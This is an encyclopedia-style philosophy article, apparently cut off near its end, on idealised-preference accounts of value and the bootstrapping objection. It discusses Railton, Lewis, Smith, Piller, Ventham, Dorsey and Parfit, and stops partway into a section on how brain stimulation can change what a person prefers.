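# Idealised-preference accounts of value and the bootstrapping objection

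## What idealised-preference accounts of value say

According to idealised-preference accounts, something is valuable because a person would prefer it if she were better informed, more coherent or more reflective. These accounts belong both to the theory of well-being, which studies what makes a life go well for the person living it, and to metaethics, which studies what value and morality are. Henry Sidgwick formulated one in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls gave a well-known one in 1971. A standing objection, called the bootstrapping objection, is that they let attitudes create value merely by being held. Critics argue that a person's present preferences come from a brain, a culture and a life story that could easily have been different, and that refining those preferences cannot give them an authority they lacked to begin with.

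### Why actual preferences are not enough

On the simplest preference theory, what is good for a person is getting what she wants. This explains why a season ticket to the opera is good for one woman and would be wasted on her brother. But people sometimes want things that do them no good. In an example of Bernard Williams's, a man who would like a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He wants to drink what is in his glass, but drinking it would make him ill. Similarly, an owner might spend his afternoons trying to make his puppy happy when it is actually a simple robot that feels nothing. If he learned the truth, he would stop caring about it in that way. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) describes someone who wants to see a man hanged until she learns that he is the defence attorney and not the accused. The later attitude seems better than the earlier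 one, and the information seems responsible for the improvement.

Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things they would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire for pineapple although he would love the taste if he tried it. Pineapple could still be good for him even though he is now indifferent to it.

The petrol case is easy in one respect, because the man already wants gin and only his belief needs correcting. The same is true of the owner, who wanted a living creature to be happy and was wrong about whether he had one. A defender of the simple theory could handle both cases by counting only desires that do not rest on a mistake about means.

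Circular preferences are a harder case. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, Rome to Athens, and Athens to Paris. Starting with a ticket to Athens, she will pay a euro to swap it for Rome, another to swap Rome for Paris, and a third to swap Paris for Athens. She now holds the ticket she started with and is three euros poorer. She could have these preferences even if she knew every fact about the three cities. If she noticed the circle, she might drop one of the preferences, but her existing wants may not settle which one. An idealisation that gives her a single ranking therefore has to do more than correct a false belief, and it matters a great deal what else it relies on.

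### The definition and the word "because"

On an idealised-preference account, X is valuable relative to A if and only if, and because, A would have certain attitudes towards X after some idealisation. The attitudes may be desires, judgements, commitments or plans. "Relative to A" means that the value of X gives A reasons to act, though it may give someone else none. The idealisation procedure is the change we imagine in A before consulting her attitudes. It usually includes giving her full information, and may also include vividly imagining what each option would be like, removing inconsistencies, and reflecting and arguing at length. Another such procedure is Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly confronts her desires with the relevant facts to see which desires survive.

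The "because" makes the account stronger than an "if and only if" claim. Suppose that value exists whatever anyone thinks of it, and that a perfectly informed person would detect it and come to want whatever has it. Then X would be valuable if and only if A would want it after idealisation, but the idealised-preference account would still be false, since A's wanting would be a response to value and would not produce it.

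Plato raised the same issue about piety in the *Euthyphro*. Do the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious, or are the acts pious because the gods love them? In the first case, the gods' love tracks piety, meaning that it responds to something that is there anyway. In the second, it constitutes piety, meaning that it makes the acts pious. Elections involve the same distinction. An exit poll may match the official count every time, but it only tracks how people voted, while the votes themselves make someone mayor.

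Idealised-preference accounts hold that idealised preferences constitute value. According to Sobel, the relevant desires must ground what is good for a person, not merely covary with it or be necessary or sufficient for it. In *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, Kawall (2006) defends theories that make a parallel claim about morality. On these theories, an ideal observer's approval makes actions right, so the observer does more than reliably detect which actions are right.

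Agreement among idealised people would not settle whether their attitudes explain value or value explains their attitudes. If everyone with full information would want the same things, a believer in independent value will say that they have all discovered what is valuable, and an idealiser will say that their shared attitudes make those things valuable.

### The main versions

Sidgwick and Rawls describe informed choice by the person herself. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which reprints his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", introduces an ideal advisor, an improved version of the person, who forms wishes on her behalf. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, starts from what "we" would be disposed to value. His paper comes from a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), in which Michael Smith defended a related theory of moral rightness.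 Smith later built that theory around agreement among fully rational agents. More recently, Joe Carlsmith has examined a broad version of the idealised-preference view under the name "idealizing subjectivism".

| Account | Whose attitudes | Idealised how | What they fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | The person's own | She foresees the consequences of every course open to her and imagines them adequately | Her good on the whole |
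| Rawls | The person's own | She chooses a plan of life after careful deliberation, with the relevant facts in view | Her good |
| Railton | Those of an improved self, wanting on behalf of the actual one | Full information, unlimited imagination, faultless reasoning about means | Her non-moral good |
| Lewis | "Ours": the speaker's and those of people like her | The fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing | What is a value, of whatever kind |
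| Michael Smith | Those of all fully rational agents | Full information and a maximally coherent set of desires | Reasons for action, including moral ones |
| Carlsmith | The agent's own | Left open among several procedures | Whatever is valuable relative to the agent |

Railton treats the informed person as an advisor to his actual self because the two have different needs. A guidebook, for example, may be worth buying for an ignorant tourist but is useless to someone who knows everything. Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, though he cannot tell, and milk would make him worse.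 Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want clear fluids.

Even this two-step question can give the wrong answer. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes a man whose strongest desire is to die if he ever becomes stupider than he was. A+ may share that desire. But when the brilliant A+ imagines having A's ordinary mind, he imagines a catastrophic decline, and so he would want to die. A has lost nothing, so this is plainly no guide to his interests. The post offers two repairs. The first defines the desire relative to A's actual capacities, so that A+ wants to be no stupider than A. In the second, A+ supposes that he is, and always has been, in A's condition, and then asks what he wants. Either repair seems to resolve the example, though a commenter on the post doubted that anyone could coherently use knowledge he was also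 supposing himself to lack.

A more basic difficulty is how far A+ may depart from A. The post's author argues that if A+ gains only full information and sound reasoning about means, he has no licence to revise A's ultimate ends, and one might as well say that A's good is whatever would best fulfil the ultimate desires he already has. Railton apparently replied, when the author put this to him, that learning a great deal about the world could itself change what a person ultimately wants. That is surely true as psychology, but suppose that learning all the facts about snails gave humans, for no intelligible reason, an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. The author thinks this desire would show a flaw in how we are built and would carry no authority. A commenter was more willing to accept that counting grass would be good for us in such a world, and thought we have little reason to believe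 we live in it. The commenter added that fully informed people would know how the desire had arisen and might well want to be rid of it. This last reply helps only if the wish to be rid of the desire has more authority than the desire itself, and full information alone does not establish that it does.

Railton's account also fits poorly with the "because" in the definition. On his view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the whole set of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances on which Lonnie-Plus would draw. Lonnie-Plus's wish follows from those facts, so Lonnie's real interest explains the wish rather than being created by it. By the strict definition, then, the advisor tracks Lonnie's interest. But that interest still depends on human likings. The facts include what Lonnie already likes and what he could come to like, and Railton says explicitly that value of this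 kind exists only because humans do. Someone who worries that human likings are an accident of history can raise that worry about these facts as easily as about the advisor's wishes.

Lewis starts from the schema that something is a value exactly when we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value it. To complete the schema, one has to say what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. Lewis takes valuing to be a desire to desire, so an addict who craves a drug but wishes he did not crave it does not count as valuing it. Nolan (2021) notes in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis himself called the resulting account "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

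Smith requires more than Lewis does. According to *The Moral Problem* (1994), to say that people have a reason to do something in given circumstances is to imply that all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances, whatever desires they started with. If fully rational agents would not converge in this way, all such claims are false. Smith had already allowed for that outcome in his contribution to the 1989 symposium, since a philosopher can analyse a concept correctly and then conclude that nothing fits it. Convergence would weaken the bootstrapping objection considerably, because if all starting desires led to the same conclusions, it would hardly matter which ones people happened to start with. But it is a very large assumption that humans would converge, let alone every possible rational creature.

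Carlsmith's version is the most permissive. He allows the idealisation to include anything from better information to a long negotiation among conflicting parts of a person. He is sympathetic to the view but also criticises it, and he doubts that these procedures would all give a single determinate answer.

### A person's good, her reasons and morality

The table's last column does not distinguish between three subjects that can differ. A person's good is what benefits her. Her reasons are the considerations that favour her doing one thing rather than another. Moral value, or rightness, concerns how anyone ought to act when other people's interests are also at stake.

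Self-sacrifice shows that what a person has reason to do can differ from what is good for her. A well-informed woman may prefer, with excellent reason, to give her life for her children, but that does not make her death good for her. Sobel notes that theorists of well-being have therefore counted only some of a person's informed desires towards her good, and have struggled to say which. Theorists of reasons do not need to make this distinction. If Williams is right that a person's reasons depend on what she could come to want by sound deliberation, the woman's concern for her children can give her reasons whether or not acting on it benefits her.

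Morality requires a further step, and the versions take it differently. Ideal observer theories, which Kawall traces to Roderick Firth's work of 1952 and, more controversially, to David Hume and Adam Smith, appeal to the attitudes of an imagined spectator who knows everything relevant. These attitudes may conflict with the agent's own preferences. Railton distinguishes an individual's non-moral good from moral rightness, which he connects with what would be rational from a social point of view. He accepts that Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him, can agree that his conduct is unjust, ask why that should matter to him, and may have no reason to behave better. Many people dislike this consequence, and Michael Smith wants to rule it out. He holds that if an action is right, a fully rational person would want to do it, so a knave who sees that it is right and is unmoved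 has failed in rationality.

These differences affect how much anyone should mind if preferences turn out to be accidents. Almost nobody minds that pineapple is good for one person and not for another because their tongues developed differently. Sobel observes that most people readily let desires settle matters of mere taste. It is much more disturbing to think that cruelty is wrong only because of how our sympathies happened to develop. A theory that covers both taste and cruelty has to show that the accident is tolerable in the case of cruelty too.

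### What draws people to these accounts

An obvious attraction of idealising preferences is that it allows what a person wants now to differ from what is good for her. People often discover that they wanted the wrong thing, which would be impossible if wanting something made it good. Idealisation also fits the way people deliberate: they ask how they would feel if they understood the situation better, or sleep on a decision made in anger. David Enoch has challenged defenders to explain why, if preferences make things valuable, anyone should want to improve them first, but it is hard to deny that people do deliberate this way.

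The accounts allow only some kinds of error about value. On the theory Lewis defends, we can be wrong about what we would value under ideal conditions, and we can value the wrong thing under poor ones, but we cannot value the wrong thing under ideal conditions. Lewis thought this explained why people who inquire into values ignore that possibility. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that they do ignore it. Someone may care a great deal about having her surroundings spotless and still doubt that spotlessness is of great value. If she would rather not care so much, Lewis can answer that she lacks the desire to desire it. But this answer fails if she is content to care and still has her doubts. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not captured the ordinary concept of value, and that his theory may do better as a proposal for reforming it.

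A second attraction of these accounts is that they tie value to motivation. It would be strange if something could be good for a person yet fail to motivate her at all, however well she came to understand it. Michael Smith's "moral problem" concerns three claims that seem plausible individually but are hard to combine: moral judgements express beliefs, they bring some motive with them, and motives involve desires, which are different states from beliefs. Theories like Smith's and Lewis's are meant to reconcile these claims by treating the judgement that something is right or valuable as a belief about what one would desire under suitable conditions. A person can hold that belief without having the desire, for example when she is depressed, and Smith counts this mismatch as a failure of rationality. Railton accepts a looser connection. He thinks someone who becomes vividly convinced that her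 informed self would not want her to pursue something will usually feel that this counts against pursuing it, and he is content for that connection to be "merely psychological".

Idealisation may break the tie between what is good for a person and what that person cares about. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants only to turn on the radio. There is a music festival near his flat, and although he has no feeling for music now, he would become a devoted fan if he were fully acquainted with it. Zhuang finds it counter-intuitive that going would be good for him. The case resembles Sobel's pineapple example, but there is a seemingly decisive difference, because the person in Sobel's example would enjoy the fruit as he is now, whereas David's tastes would have to change first.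 Railton can reply that A+, to be a good advisor, must take account of how A would actually experience the festival. This reply works for an evening out, but it is less clear what A+ should recommend when A is choosing whether to acquire the tastes in the first place.

The accounts also appeal to people who cannot believe in values that exist independently of anyone's attitudes. Lewis says that his theory needs no entities beyond those we must believe in anyway, because it reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. Kawall recommends ideal observer theories on similar grounds, because they allow moral opinions to be correct or incorrect without any "queer" moral facts. This leaves more objectivity than the word "subjectivism" suggests. Railton fairly calls himself a moral realist, since whether milk is good for Lonnie depends on what Lonnie is like and not on what anyone believes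 about it.

That dependence is the drawback of such an economical theory. If facts about value are facts about our psychology, it seems that different things would have been valuable if our psychology had been different. Lewis denies that his theory quite implies this, but he admits that "it comes too close for comfort". A defender can tie the word "value" to the dispositions we actually have, so that even if human beings had been disposed to prize cruelty, it would still not have been what we now call a value. But those human beings could have tied their own word to their own dispositions, and they would then have said that kindness was not a value.

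## The bootstrapping objection and its premises

People who prized cruelty could defend their values as we defend ours, by saying that they would still hold them after learning all the facts. If this defence justifies our values, it seems to justify theirs too, so critics conclude that it justifies neither. They compare it to lifting oneself off the ground by one's own bootstraps. The comparison comes from a debate about whether intentions give people reasons to act, and only some of the arguments in that debate also apply to preferences.

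### Whether intending to act gives a reason to act

Michael Bratman introduced the term in his 1981 paper "Intention and Means-End Reasoning", where he asked whether intending to do something can create a reason to do it. Suppose a student thinks she has better reason to revise tonight than to go to a party. The reasons for revising weigh 10 and those for the party weigh 9, but out of weakness she decides on the party. If her intention were itself a reason weighing 2, the reasons for the party would now outweigh those for revising by 11 to 10, and she would have turned a bad decision into a good one simply by making it. Matthew Noah Smith finds in *One dogma of philosophy of action* (2015) that almost every later writer on the subject has taken up Bratman's version of this argument.

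Bratman was more relaxed about bootstrapping than his successors. According to Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, he thought in 1981 that a theory of intentions had to limit the problem, and he accepted that even an irrational intention can sometimes make it rational to do what one intends. Others rejected bootstrapping outright. Richard Holton wrote in 2004 that an intention surely cannot give someone a reason she would otherwise lack, since people could then give themselves reasons just by intending things. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, says he learned the point from Bratman's 1987 book. He argues that adopting a pointless, stupid or harmful end does not give anyone a reason to pursue it.

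Broome's main example, from 2001, is a trip to Paris. The reasons against going slightly outweigh the reasons for it, but you miscalculate and decide to go. You notice the mistake before you have spent anything. You should plainly change your mind. But if your intention were a reason to go, it might tip the balance, and then you should stick to your wrong decision. Broome makes a similar case against treating beliefs as reasons for whatever follows from them. Every proposition follows from itself, so every belief would be a reason for itself, which is absurd.

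Bratman and Broome use "bootstrapping" for the problem of whether an attitude can create a reason at all. Epistemologists use the word for a different problem, circular evidence, in which someone relies on a source of information to confirm that the same source is reliable. For example, a driver might conclude that her fuel gauge is accurate because it has always matched her beliefs about the fuel level, when she got those beliefs from the gauge.

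Broome still has to explain why it is irrational to intend an end and refuse the necessary means. He answers that rationality governs the combination of your attitudes, requiring that if you intend the end and believe the means necessary, you intend the means. You can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end. It does not follow that you have a reason to take the means, just as it does not follow from "necessarily, bachelors are unmarried" that Tom, who is a bachelor, is necessarily unmarried. Nor does a reason to do one of two things always give you a reason to do each. In Broome's example, you have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself, but this gives you no reason at all to kill yourself.

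This matters for idealisation because coherence is the same kind of requirement. The woman with circular preferences about Paris, Rome and Athens would become coherent by giving up any one of her three preferences, so the demand for coherence does not support the two she keeps.

### Piller's defence of attitudes as reasons

Piller argues that Broome's objection fails in all its versions. One version assumes that something cannot come from nothing, so nobody can create a reason by a mere act of mind. But people do something very similar whenever they make a promise. Before I promise to feed your cat, I have no particular reason to feed it, and afterwards I do. Piller explains this by separating a fact about what counts as a reason from the thing that counts. Promises already counted as reasons before I made mine, so I gave myself a reason to feed your cat just by creating the promise.

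A defender of idealised preferences can say the same. On her view, it was true all along that whatever a person would want after idealisation is valuable relative to that person. People bring particular things under this principle by acquiring preferences, and there is nothing magical about that. Matthew Noah Smith makes a related point about love, which seems to give people reasons even though it is an attitude. He adds that we need to know which relations to an action give someone a reason to perform it. Having promised to do something gives a person a reason to do it, but merely being able to afford it does not. The comparison with promising therefore shows that attitudes could create value, but not that preferences do.

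Piller answers Broome's point about self-supporting beliefs with some probability theory. On a Bayesian view, a reason for a belief is something that can raise a person's confidence in it. Suppose she is unsure whether she smells smoke. A rule due to Richard Jeffrey gives her new confidence that there is a fire:

P_new(fire) = P_old(fire | smoke) × P_new(smoke) + P_old(fire | no smoke) × P_new(no smoke)

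Suppose she thinks fire is 80% likely if there is smoke and 10% likely if there is none. When she gives smoke a probability of 20%, her confidence in fire is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 24%. If her confidence in smoke rises to 90%, her confidence in fire rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 73%. Her belief about smoke has given her a reason to believe there is a fire. If we replace "fire" with "smoke" throughout, the formula becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1, because smoke is certain given smoke and impossible given no smoke. The result is 90%, the confidence she already had, so her belief about smoke adds no support to itself. Beliefs can therefore be reasons for other beliefs without any belief being a reason for itself.

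This is a good reply for beliefs, but it does not help someone who hopes that preferences can support themselves. If preferences are like beliefs in this respect, a person who asks what reason she has to want a life in music does not answer her question by observing that she wants one.

Piller agrees with Broome that a mistaken decision to go to Paris gives you no reason to go. His explanation is that irrational starting points do not yield rational results. He imagines a philosopher who has been rejected repeatedly, still believes himself better than average, and infers that his luck must change. The inference is faultless, but the conclusion is as unreasonable as the belief he began with. Since this would be true whatever reasons turned out to be, Piller thinks it cannot count against attitudes in particular. On his view, attitudes can be reasons as long as nothing is wrong with them. Matthew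 Noah Smith argues similarly that we should not judge all intentions by weak-willed ones, just as we should not judge all tubas by the sound of one that fell down the stairs.

There are also cases in which a decision does seem to create a reason. Piller describes someone who can help only one of two equally deserving people and decides to toss a coin, with heads for the first person and tails for the second. She could just as well have assigned them the other way round. Once the coin has landed heads, though, she has a strong reason to help the first person, but only because of her earlier decision. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, lists T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang among philosophers who allow intentions this power only in ties, where a person has sufficient reason for each of several options. White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues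 that theories which leave out intentions and derive the reasons for taking a means entirely from the reasons for the end go wrong when several options are permissible. Perhaps preferences can break ties too, but on an idealised-preference account they have to do far more, because there are no independent values to narrow the choice down to a tie.

The debate about intentions therefore helps a critic of these accounts less than the shared name suggests. Piller's principle is about defective attitudes, and a desire for a life in music is not defective merely because other parents would have produced a daughter who wanted to farm. The critic needs a further claim about preferences that are not defective but have nothing special to recommend them, and that claim is open to dispute. In another of Piller's examples, someone is thirsty because she has pointlessly refused to drink for a whole day,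 and she still has a reason to drink. Piller regards thirst as a special case, because it is a bad state that drinking ends, so the example does not settle what to say about ambitions or ideals.

### Ventham's modest authority

In *You Only Get Out What You Put In*, Ventham (2025) moves the discussion from intentions to desires. She defends the view that what people ought to do depends on what they want, and she distinguishes two complaints called bootstrapping. One is that desires produce conflicting oughts. Philippa wants to become a great philosopher, so she ought to get out of bed and work, but it is a cold morning and she also wants to stay in bed, so she ought to do that too. The other complaint is that some desires are the wrong kind of source for oughts. It seems to follow that Beadie ought to kick a puppy because she would like to do some harm, that River ought to take an officemate's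 cake because he feels like stealing cake, and that Cedric ought to tell a sexist joke because he hopes to impress sexist friends.

Ventham resolves the conflict by relating each ought to a particular desire or set of desires, much as people already say that someone ought legally to do one thing and morally to do another. She compares oughts to physical forces, several of which can act on a body at once even though it moves in only one direction. Philippa cares more about philosophy than about lying in, so the ought that comes from philosophy is stronger and will normally determine what she ought to do overall.

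Ventham replies to the worry about wrong sources that an ought has only as much authority as the desire behind it. Beadie's immoral desire produces an immoral ought, and Philippa's wish to stay in bed produces a weak one because she gives that wish little importance. Ventham thinks people who find such oughts shocking have mistaken them for moral or overall oughts. She points out that someone who pulls on her shoelaces does exert a force, and is wrong only if she expects it to lift her into the air.

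This is convincing about Philippa, because both desires are hers and she knows which matters more to her. It is less clear that this modest authority is enough for a standard of value. Ventham offers two kinds of answer to the question of what makes one desire more important than another. The first is to rank a person's desires by how strongly she feels them, how often they recur, how well they fit with her other desires and how far she identifies with them. But these are further facts about her psychology, and with a different upbringing Philippa might have identified with her leisure and regarded philosophy as a passing whim. The second is to rank desires by an external standard, such as a moral code. Ventham is free to do this, since she claims only that an ought requires the presence of a desire. But someone who thinks that preferences are what make things valuable cannot use a moral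 code until she has explained it in terms of preferences.

Ventham admits that unless Beadie has other desires that count against kicking puppies, which we could appeal to, we may have no good way to reason with her, although we can still denounce what she does by our own standards. That may be acceptable in a theory of what people have some reason to do. In a theory of value, it means that when our standards clash with Beadie's, each side's standards have the authority of that side's desires.

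### A pill for wanting what you already have

The most direct case about value concerns changing one's desires to suit one's circumstances. The blog post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a version Richard Arneson gave in 2006. A person with a spouse, friends and a devotion to philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that will instantly replace these attachments with other desires, with no side effects.

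Dale Dorsey's version is about Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests and become one, or she can take a pill that will permanently make her want to remain a pilot on Earth. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, and many people agree, but it is hard to explain why within a preference theory.

Suppose that a person's welfare is the total strength of her fulfilled desires minus the total strength of her unfulfilled ones. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, gives Faith's ambition to be an astronaut a strength of 5. If she does nothing, the ambition remains unfulfilled and she scores −5. If she passes the tests, she scores +5. If she takes the pill, she loses that ambition and gains an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is, so she again scores +5. Both options are 10 points better than doing nothing, and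 on this theory she has no reason to prefer one to the other.

Yu thinks the case seems puzzling because readers assume Faith has desires that the description leaves out. Faith probably wants to keep ambitions that are central to who she is, and she probably dislikes altering her mind with drugs. If she has a desire of strength 3 to keep her ambition, the pill would frustrate it. But the pill might also give her the opposite desire, to be rid of the ambition, and then fulfil it.

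| Faith's desires | Score as an astronaut | Score after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Career desires only | 5 | 5 |
| She also wants to keep her ambition (3) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The pill adds an opposite desire (3) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| The pill adds a stronger opposite desire (6) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |

With realistic desires, the theory implies that Faith should not take the pill. But a powerful enough pill restores the tie, as the last row shows, and an even more powerful one would make taking it the better choice. Yu accepts this. He compares Faith without any hidden desires to a small child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily be made to want vanilla, so that it would not matter which she got.

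Idealising the preferences does not break the tie. Dorsey (2018) points out in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* that we can imagine the pill changing both what Faith wants now and what she would want after idealisation. We can also suppose that she is fully informed and rational before and after she takes it.

An account like Sidgwick's seems to do better only if we apply it before Faith takes the pill. It asks which future she would now prefer if she foresaw and vividly imagined all of them. Before taking the pill, she would prefer to be an astronaut. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, observes that this gives Dorsey the verdict he wants without any special theory of prudence. But the day after she takes the pill, she will prefer her future as a pilot, so the account favours whichever ambition she has when we ask. A critic will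 say that an upbringing, like the pill, changes what people prefer, but slowly and without their choosing it.

In his own reply, Dorsey distinguishes how well off Faith would be from what she has reason to do. He agrees that she would be equally well off either way, but he holds that her reasons come only from things that are good for her whether or not she takes the pill. Being an astronaut is one of these and has a weight of 5, but being a pilot would become good for her only if she took the pill, so it gives her no reason. In his later book *A Theory of Prudence*, he says that a fact cannot count in favour of an action if it would be a reason only because the person had performed that action. Heathwood describes this as a ban on bootstrapping. Dorsey calls taking the pill "aprudent", meaning neither prudent nor imprudent, but he still thinks Faith acts imprudently because she passes up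 the chance to become an astronaut.

The ban seems too strict. Yu describes a man who badly wants to be taller. Nothing will make him grow, and he would be much better off if he came to want the height he has, so he surely has some reason to change his desire. Heathwood's example is Steven, who is severely depressed and does not care about the weather, now or later. Either of two drugs will cure him, but one will also make him love cold weather and the other warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, which is cold. He should obviously take the drug that makes him love the cold, but the benefit depends on a preference he will have only if he takes it, and it is hard to see how Dorsey can count that benefit.

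Heathwood also replaces Faith's pill with ordinary reflection. Suppose that if she thought about her choice a little longer, she would come to prefer being a pilot, though she would learn nothing new and already imagines both careers fully. Dorsey's principle implies that it would be a mistake for her to keep thinking. Heathwood finds this implausible, and he finds the same verdict even less plausible for a man choosing between white and grey paint who would switch to grey if he thought longer. He concludes that prudence really is neutral between getting what one wants and wanting what one gets.

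Heathwood's variation is also awkward for idealisers, since many idealisation procedures consist largely of thinking for longer. If reflection merely replaces one preference with another, it is unclear why the new preference should have more authority than one produced by a pill. It would have more if reflection helped Faith notice something about the two careers that made one worth preferring. But an idealiser who relied on that would be treating her later preference as tracking a value that was already there.

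### Parfit's regress argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit gave a more general reason for doubting that value can rest on desires. A man may run every morning because he wants to be fit. He may want to be fit because he wants a long life, and want a long life because he wants to see his grandchildren grow up. On a desire-based theory, each desire in this chain can give him a reason for having the one before it. But the chain has to end with a desire that no further desire supports, and according to the theory he has no reason to have that one. Parfit thought this desire could not then give him reasons to have other desires or to act, and he described such theories as built on sand.

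Full information would not give the man reasons for his basic desires. It might show him that running is bad for his knees, or that long life is less likely than he supposed. His wish to see his grandchildren grow up might well survive these discoveries, but that would not mean he had a reason for it. Parfit thought that reasons come from the things people want and from what those things are like. The nature of agony, for instance, gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it.

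The argument assumes that a desire can give someone reasons only if she has a reason to have it. Promises seem to be a counterexample to the general idea. Even if I had no reason to promise to feed your cat, I still have a reason to feed it. Piller's principle does not support Parfit here either, because lacking a reason for a desire is different from having the desire irrationally. In Parfit's defence, a pointless promise binds me partly because you are relying on it, and that is a reason I did not create by promising. A desire theorist cannot appeal to such an independent reason, since on her theory no further reason supports a final desire. She can insist that explanations have to end somewhere and that hers end with what people ultimately want. This position is respectable, but she has to accept that nothing recommends those ultimate wants over any others.

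Parfit's argument does not rely on history, and would apply even if every possible human being ended up with the same ultimate desires. The objection from contingency needs only a weaker premise, that a desire without reasons behind it has no more authority than its alternatives, rather than no authority at all.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose an adopted girl grows up among musicians and comes to want a life devoted to music. She is now well informed and coherent, and she still wants that life. The adoption agency nearly placed her with a farming family instead. If it had, she would have come to want a life on the land, and she would now be well informed and coherent and still want to farm. The critic makes the following argument about her and everyone else.

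1. *Origin.* Causes that did not respond to worth produced our present preferences, and they could easily have produced others.
2. *No-privilege.* A preference with such an origin has, merely because someone holds it, no better claim than the preferences that those causes would have produced instead.
3. *Inheritance.* Idealisation works on present preferences and adds no authority of its own, so its output has no better claim than its input.
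4. *Demand.* A standard of value worth tracking needs a better claim than its rivals have.

*Conclusion.* Our idealised preferences are not a standard of value worth tracking.

Here a "claim" is a claim to authority. A standard has a claim on someone if she ought to be guided by it, which is more than being inclined to follow it. None of the philosophers discussed above states the argument in this form. This reconstruction combines the worry about contingency with the idea, common to Piller and Ventham, that an attitude cannot pass on more authority than it has.

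The conclusion follows from the premises. Let P be the woman's actual preferences, Q the preferences she would have had on the farm, I(P) the result of idealising P, and c(X) the strength of X's claim. By Origin and No-privilege, c(P) ≤ c(Q). By Inheritance, c(I(P)) ≤ c(P), so c(I(P)) ≤ c(Q). By Demand, a standard is worth tracking only if its claim is stronger than that of every rival. Q is a rival to I(P), so I(P) is not worth tracking. The same reasoning would have applied to her idealised preferences if she had grown up on the farm.

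The proof works only if "no better claim" means "at most as strong a claim". If the claims of P and Q could not be compared, neither would be better, but the inequalities would not hold and the proof would fail. The phrase "merely because someone holds it" in the second premise also leaves open that a preference has a better claim for some other reason, for example because its object is independently worth wanting. The critic can rule this out only because her opponents think that preferences constitute value. On their view, there is no independent worth for a preference to respond to, and any additional authority would have to come from the idealisation, which the third premise excludes.

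A defender might complain that Q is a poor rival, since it includes all the mistakes the farmer's daughter would have made before she became well informed. The natural rival to I(P) is I(Q), the outcome of idealising the farmer's preferences. To make that comparison, the critic needs a slightly stronger version of Inheritance, on which idealisation neither adds nor removes authority. Then I(P) has exactly the same claim as P, I(Q) has exactly the same claim as Q, and I(P) still has no better claim than I(Q). Someone who thinks idealisation adds authority will reject both versions.

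Replies to the argument differ in which premise they reject. The Origin premise depends partly on evidence about brains, cultures and lives. Showing that preferences have causes is not enough to establish it, because those causes must also have been insensitive to worth and easily able to produce different preferences. That is easy to believe about a love of music, but much harder to believe about the wish to avoid agony. Some philosophers reject No-privilege because they think the cause of an attitude is irrelevant to its merits. Others reject it because they think a preference formed in freedom has a better claim than one formed under oppression, even though both have causes.

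Inheritance is the premise that idealisers most need to resist, and they could use a jury as a model. Twelve people picked at random have no special authority over a defendant, but after they hear the evidence and deliberate, their verdict has an authority that their first impressions lacked. The critic can reply that jurors are trying to discover whether the defendant did it, which is settled before they meet. If idealisation is like that, preferences track value and do not constitute it. The convergence that Michael Smith hopes for suggests a different answer. If it occurred, I(P) and I(Q) would be identical, so idealisation would have removed the rival that matters most.

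Of the objection's premises, Ventham's defence of desires gives most reason to question the Demand premise. A defender can grant that the musician's preferences have no better claim than the farmer's but deny that they need one, because value is simply what matters to the people who have it.

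## How neural, cultural and biographical causes shape preferences

The Origin premise claims that the causes of our preferences could easily have produced different preferences, and that these causes did not respond to worth. Evidence for the first claim is not always evidence for the second. For example, a woman who looks out of the window and believes it is raining would have believed otherwise on a dry day, but her belief still responded to the weather. Medicine provides the clearest cases of causes that change what someone wants without the person learning anything about it.

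### Brain stimulation and dopamine drugs

Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014), in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, describe "Mr. B.", a patient who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that helps process reward. Within six months his symptom score fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). At about that time he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. For decades he had listened to the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch-language songs, without caring much about music. Now he bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he played almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he ignored Johnny Cash and went back to his old favourites.

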